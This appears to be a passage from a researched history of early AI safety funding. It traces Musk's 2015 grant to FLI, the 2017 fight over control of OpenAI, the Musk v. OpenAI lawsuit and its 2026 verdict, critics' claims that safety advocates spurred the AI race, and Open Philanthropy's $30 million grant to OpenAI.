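By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not be enough. Sutskever wrote to Musk in July that the lab needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought general AI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. According to Brockman's notes from a meeting that month, Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

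They then disagreed about who would control the new company. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk told the jury that he would have appointed four members of a 12-member board, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors came in. Altman testified that Musk would not agree to a contract saying his control was temporary. Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

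Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that could leave one person in absolute control of general AI, according to notes that Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk in August 2017. Musk had objected to DeepMind on similar grounds. His demands suggest that he cared about who held the power as well as about dispersing it. They do not prove that his fear of concentrated power was insincere, since he may have trusted himself more than Page or Hassabis.

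The others rejected his terms in September. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and he resigned from the board, effective 21 February. Musk says his co-founders went back on an agreement and wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. Metz and colleagues, citing four people familiar with the matter, report that he had planned to wrest control of the lab from them. The two accounts differ over who acted in bad faith, but in both he left after a dispute about control of a company he had agreed should make a profit.

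Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Musk's later company, xAI, was for-profit from the start. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, he said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI too. He said his objection was to turning a nonprofit into a business.

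### The lawsuit and the question of conditions

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June, the day before a hearing. In August he filed a new suit in federal court. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed many of its 26 claims early on. The most important remaining claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a business.

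Musk claimed that he had given the money on conditions that still bound OpenAI years later. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge was inclined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring if the donations had created a trust, but that otherwise Musk would have no standing to challenge it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor of business law, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

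OpenAI's lawyers relied heavily on the fact that Musk's payments had passed through donor-advised funds. Such a fund owns the money it receives. The donor gives up control, keeping only the right to advise, and gets an immediate tax deduction in return. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court held that such a donor could not sue the fund for mismanaging his contributions. OpenAI argued that Musk had likewise given up any legal interest in the money before it reached the lab. FLI's 2015 grants also passed through a donor-advised fund, so on this argument Musk would have had little legal power over their recipients either.

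Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial. She said in January 2026 that there was "plenty of evidence" to put Musk's fraud claim before a jury, Eslinger reported. Musk sought as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the for-profit conversion that OpenAI had completed in October 2025. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy disputed that Musk's donations had come "with specific strings attached" that would last forever (Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Musk's emails show that he understood support could come with conditions. In 2016, when Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in exchange for promoting its products, he told Altman to accept only spare computing time, with "No contract".

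On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The decision depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. The time limit was three years and he had filed the federal suit in August 2024, so the cutoff was roughly August 2021. Musk testified that he concluded only in late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking its promise. But Altman had sent him the plans for the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Musk had replied by asking OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. Courthouse News reported that Musk said he had read only the bold headline of the investment terms and not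 the "fine print".

The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so nobody has decided whether Musk's donations carried binding conditions. An appeal would first have to address the time limit. Even if Musk won on that point, a court would still have to settle what he and OpenAI had agreed when he gave the money.

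## How histories and critics connect the grant and OpenAI

Writers who hold AI safety advocates responsible for OpenAI usually point to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or to the Puerto Rico conference. They rarely mention Musk's grant to FLI, although he offered the money less than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. They mainly object that people who understood the dangers of AI decided to build it and share it freely. Critics were making this objection within a week of OpenAI's launch.

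### The first criticism

On 17 December 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against OpenAI's plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, since many AIs in many hands could contain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this missed the main danger. He imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead, which he loses if he publishes their discoveries.

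This argument depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. It also depends on powerful AI being hard to control. Alexander granted that if progress were slow and control easy, OpenAI's approach would make sense, because the main worry would then be who owned the technology.

He was puzzled that Musk, Altman and Thiel had backed the project, since he believed they had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI risk. His best guess was that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw competition increasing. He did not mention that Musk was also paying for safety research.

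OpenAI's founders soon saw the essay. The correspondent who warned Musk about openness in January 2016 sent him a link to it, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever responded to Alexander's point about a hard takeoff by saying that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. The founders had therefore privately accepted part of the objection within a month of the launch.

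### The charge that safety advocates created OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has made the harshest version of the charge. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In a 2023 podcast interview he linked OpenAI to a conference on the risk of AI disaster that Musk had attended, evidently the one in Puerto Rico. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice, but he said the conference instead led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". According to Big Think, he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that he realised on the day of the launch that humanity would probably not survive.

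Yudkowsky argued, much as Alexander did, that giving everyone a copy of a powerful AI does not help if nobody knows how to control it. He also guessed that Musk chose openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite. The emails from 2015 point instead to rivalry with Google. Yudkowsky's account of the conference left out the grant programme, which Musk and FLI had planned to announce there.

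Others have made the accusation against the safety movement as a whole. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview that the scientist Michael Nielsen considered the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI. Berger did not endorse this view, but he thought the movement had not grappled with it enough. After the release of ChatGPT, a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the safety community had created the race to build general AI. This causal claim cannot be tested as it stands, because it sets aside the counterfactuals, which are the main thing in dispute.

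The argument revived in 2026, when Mallaby's biography of Hassabis appeared. One reader wrote online that *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference had led directly to Musk organising OpenAI. Another agreed that the movement had influenced Musk but asked whether he had been acting on its behalf, saying that Tegmark's request to Musk for money did not make Tegmark responsible for everything else Musk did about AI. But Tegmark described OpenAI favourably in *Life 3.0*, as a nonprofit with a humanitarian mission, so at least one leading safety advocate had welcomed it.

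Tegmark's approval is good evidence that not everyone in the movement opposed OpenAI from the beginning, but it is weak evidence that the movement created OpenAI, because he published the book in 2017, when the lab was more than a year old. Other advocates disagreed with him. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay from the same year, reports that many people in the AI risk community had tried to make a good case for OpenAI, but that none would defend its original plan as their own opinion.

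### What the causal claim needs

The safety movement's ideas reached OpenAI's founders. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman's first plan for the lab made safety a requirement. These ideas still had influence in 2018, when Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into controlling AI, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Without them, Musk might have ignored the subject or seen AI as just another industry to enter.

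The claim about the conference is harder to support. For it to be true, someone who went to Puerto Rico, or heard about it, must have done something for OpenAI that he would not otherwise have done. Altman, who was not there, made the first written proposal more than four months later and gave Google as his reason. Sutskever was there, but nobody has produced a statement from him that the meeting led him to leave Google. Musk was worried about AI before he went.

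The evidence is better for DeepMind, where two identifiable meetings gave the company a co-founder and its first financial backer. Mallaby reports that Hassabis met his co-founder, Shane Legg, at a lecture on AI safety and approached the backer, Peter Thiel, at a Singularity summit, a gathering of people interested in machines that outsmart humans. Thiel's history also suggests that Musk was not unusual in paying for both safety and AI development. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel with Tallinn as a key funder of the early safety organisations, and he was later among OpenAI's nine named donors.

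The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is the dinner that Musk and Altman had with several researchers in the summer of 2015. Christiano and Amodei attended, as did Brockman and Sutskever, so the dinner connects people from the grant round to OpenAI's founding more closely than any guest list from Puerto Rico. It also undermines some critics' complaint that Musk acted without talking to anyone who knew the field. But Altman would have had good reason to invite talented AI researchers even without FLI's competition, and Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by email.

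The grant itself could have led to OpenAI in a less obvious way. If Musk still feared in the summer of 2015 that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, he may have wanted his own lab because he did not expect research grants to be enough. This would explain why he paid for both. But he cannot have been disappointed by the grants' results, because he accepted Altman's plan before FLI announced the winners.

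### Whether rivals would have appeared anyway

Even if safety advocates did help bring OpenAI about, their help may not have been necessary. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that AI was always going to matter, that a market economy would eventually have produced several companies competing to build it, and that the founders of any rival to DeepMind would have found a noble reason for starting it. On this view, someone might have had to pitch the idea to Musk differently, or to another billionaire, but the race was likely anyway.

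That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks there would have been no race without the safety movement, but a much weaker one to a critic who thinks the movement made the race start sooner, because that critic can accept that rivals were inevitable and still regret the lost time. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's tweet, one critic argued that OpenAI had sped up changes that would mostly have happened eventually. The critic said OpenAI had strengthened the expectation that researchers should share their work, which would make it harder for a cautious lab to keep secrets later. It had also created a situation where two leading labs had to coordinate instead of one, and its published work on large language models and how they improve with scale had drawn in competitors and investors.

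Others in the discussion doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One wrote that governments struggle to cooperate even on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and that AI is harder because it is cheap to develop and moves quickly. Another asked whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had escalated the race any more than AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that DeepMind unveiled in 2016. Someone also argued that OpenAI had bought time. DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had built GPT-3 first, it might have reached general AI sooner after everyone saw what such a system would look like.

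Alexander returned to the subject in 2023 and sided with the critics. He said the original plan was to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, and that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. But DeepMind belonged to Google, and nobody can know whether Google would have let it go slowly for a decade. Some observers also think a world led by OpenAI and DeepMind was safer than the likely alternatives, such as one led by Facebook, Microsoft or a financial firm. How much harm OpenAI did therefore depends on which competitor would have come next and how soon, which cannot be determined from the history of 2015.

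### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In 2015 Musk funded AI safety research at other institutions separately from OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which also funded safety research, recommended a grant directly to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, a total of about 25 times what it had added to FLI's grant competition. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

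OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed the larger arrangement and said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The foundation thought that general AI might arrive within twenty years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation devoted only to reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The foundation also hoped that safety research inside a leading lab would gain legitimacy and offer better careers.

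The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI at first. In its explanation of the grant, it lists Alexander's essay as a source and says that OpenAI's launch announcement placed too much faith in distributing AI widely, which the foundation thought might either reduce or increase the risk. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues against Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. If OpenAI's research was on the path to superintelligence, the essay argues, a credible competitor would push DeepMind to rush, and each lab might skip safety checks for fear that the other would finish first. If the research was not on that path, the essay says, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups that worked on the real problem. The grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had ever made, and larger than its recent grants to MIRI, FLI, Bostrom's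 institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley combined. The essay also counts Karnofsky's time against the grant. Like most of the criticism, it does not mention Musk's gift to FLI.

Personal ties were closer here than in the 2015 round. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values. It disclosed all these ties, which lets outsiders discount its judgement of those leaders but does not make that judgement more independent.

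In a later interview, Karnofsky ranked the grant neither among the foundation's best nor its worst. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and that an early board seat was worth having. One supporter of the grant has argued that making the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an excellent trade. But the same supporter thought the actual acceleration was much larger and came mostly from people rather than money, because researchers and engineers who worked at OpenAI out of concern for safety might have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. These figures are guesses, but if the last one is roughly right, the foundation's endorsement could have mattered more than its $30 million.

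Later events do not favour the argument for influence. Amodei, his sister, Christiano and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. An attempt to remove Altman failed in late 2023, and *Timeline of AI safety* notes that some people saw this as a failure for AI safety. OpenAI might have paid even less attention to safety without Karnofsky on its board, but a funder who buys a board seat to change a company's decisions needs to be able to name some decisions that changed.

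If the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020 includes the foundation's $30 million grant and Musk's $38 million, then the two donors behind FLI's 2015 competition also supplied about half of OpenAI's donations in its nonprofit years. This is the strongest financial evidence connecting the competition and OpenAI, but most of the debate about the Puerto Rico conference leaves it out.

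### Musk's money and FLI's independence

A donor can also influence what an organisation is willing to say, but FLI published criticism of Musk's new lab when it had good reason to avoid offending him. Musk was its largest donor, and most of his pledge had yet to reach researchers. FLI's website carried Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, which argued that OpenAI might help to destroy humanity, as a guest post dated 17 December 2015. The essay appeared that same day, six days after FLI had posted OpenAI's announcement.

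The following August, FLI co-founder Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the safety community disagreed about openness. Many people feared that a single company would control general AI, while many others feared what would happen if everyone had it. She proposed treating different kinds of information differently. For example, a lab might publish the code that specifies a system's goals, so that the public could check it, but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving them. She thought that releasing everything needed to run a general AI before extensive testing would be "extremely unsafe". Altman, however, had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to all.

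FLI noted that such articles did not necessarily represent its views, so these are not official criticisms of Musk's lab. Still, an organisation afraid of its donor would have been unlikely to publish them. Because publishing them carried some risk, they are better evidence of FLI's independence than a statement by FLI asserting it.

The suspicion is more natural in the case of FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI by then, and he founded a competitor that year, so a pause would have held back the company he most wanted to catch. His foundation had also given FLI another $4 million since the first pledge.

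But a shared interest does not show that Musk shaped the letter. FLI had been warning about advanced AI since 2014, and the pause would have applied to Musk's own company. Prominent people who refused to sign gave reasons unrelated to him. Hassabis told Mallaby that a pause would fail unless the whole world joined, and that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so the race would be worse when it resumed. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. To show that Musk influenced FLI's position, a critic would need a draft he altered, a condition on one of his gifts, or a change in FLI's views after he donated.

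### Why the grant drops out of the record

Timelines of the field tend to mention the Puerto Rico conference but omit the grant. The 2015 highlights in *Timeline of AI safety* include OpenAI's founding, the open letter and the conference, but not the competition that Musk paid for. The 2017 entry does include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The timeline lists Musk and Open Philanthropy as key funders from 2013 to 2022, but its summaries don't explain how Musk supported the field. One history compiled in 2026 calls Open Philanthropy the field's first big donor and dates its arrival to 2015, although Musk put about five times as much as Open Philanthropy into that year's competition.

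This is probably because the two donors gave in different ways. Open Philanthropy publishes a page for each grant with the sum, the recipient and the foundation's reasons for giving, and *Timeline of AI safety* includes most of its AI safety grants. Musk's money reached researchers in dozens of mostly small awards that carried FLI's name. A historian working from published grant records will therefore find Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI much more easily than the $6 million Musk had given to safety research two years earlier.
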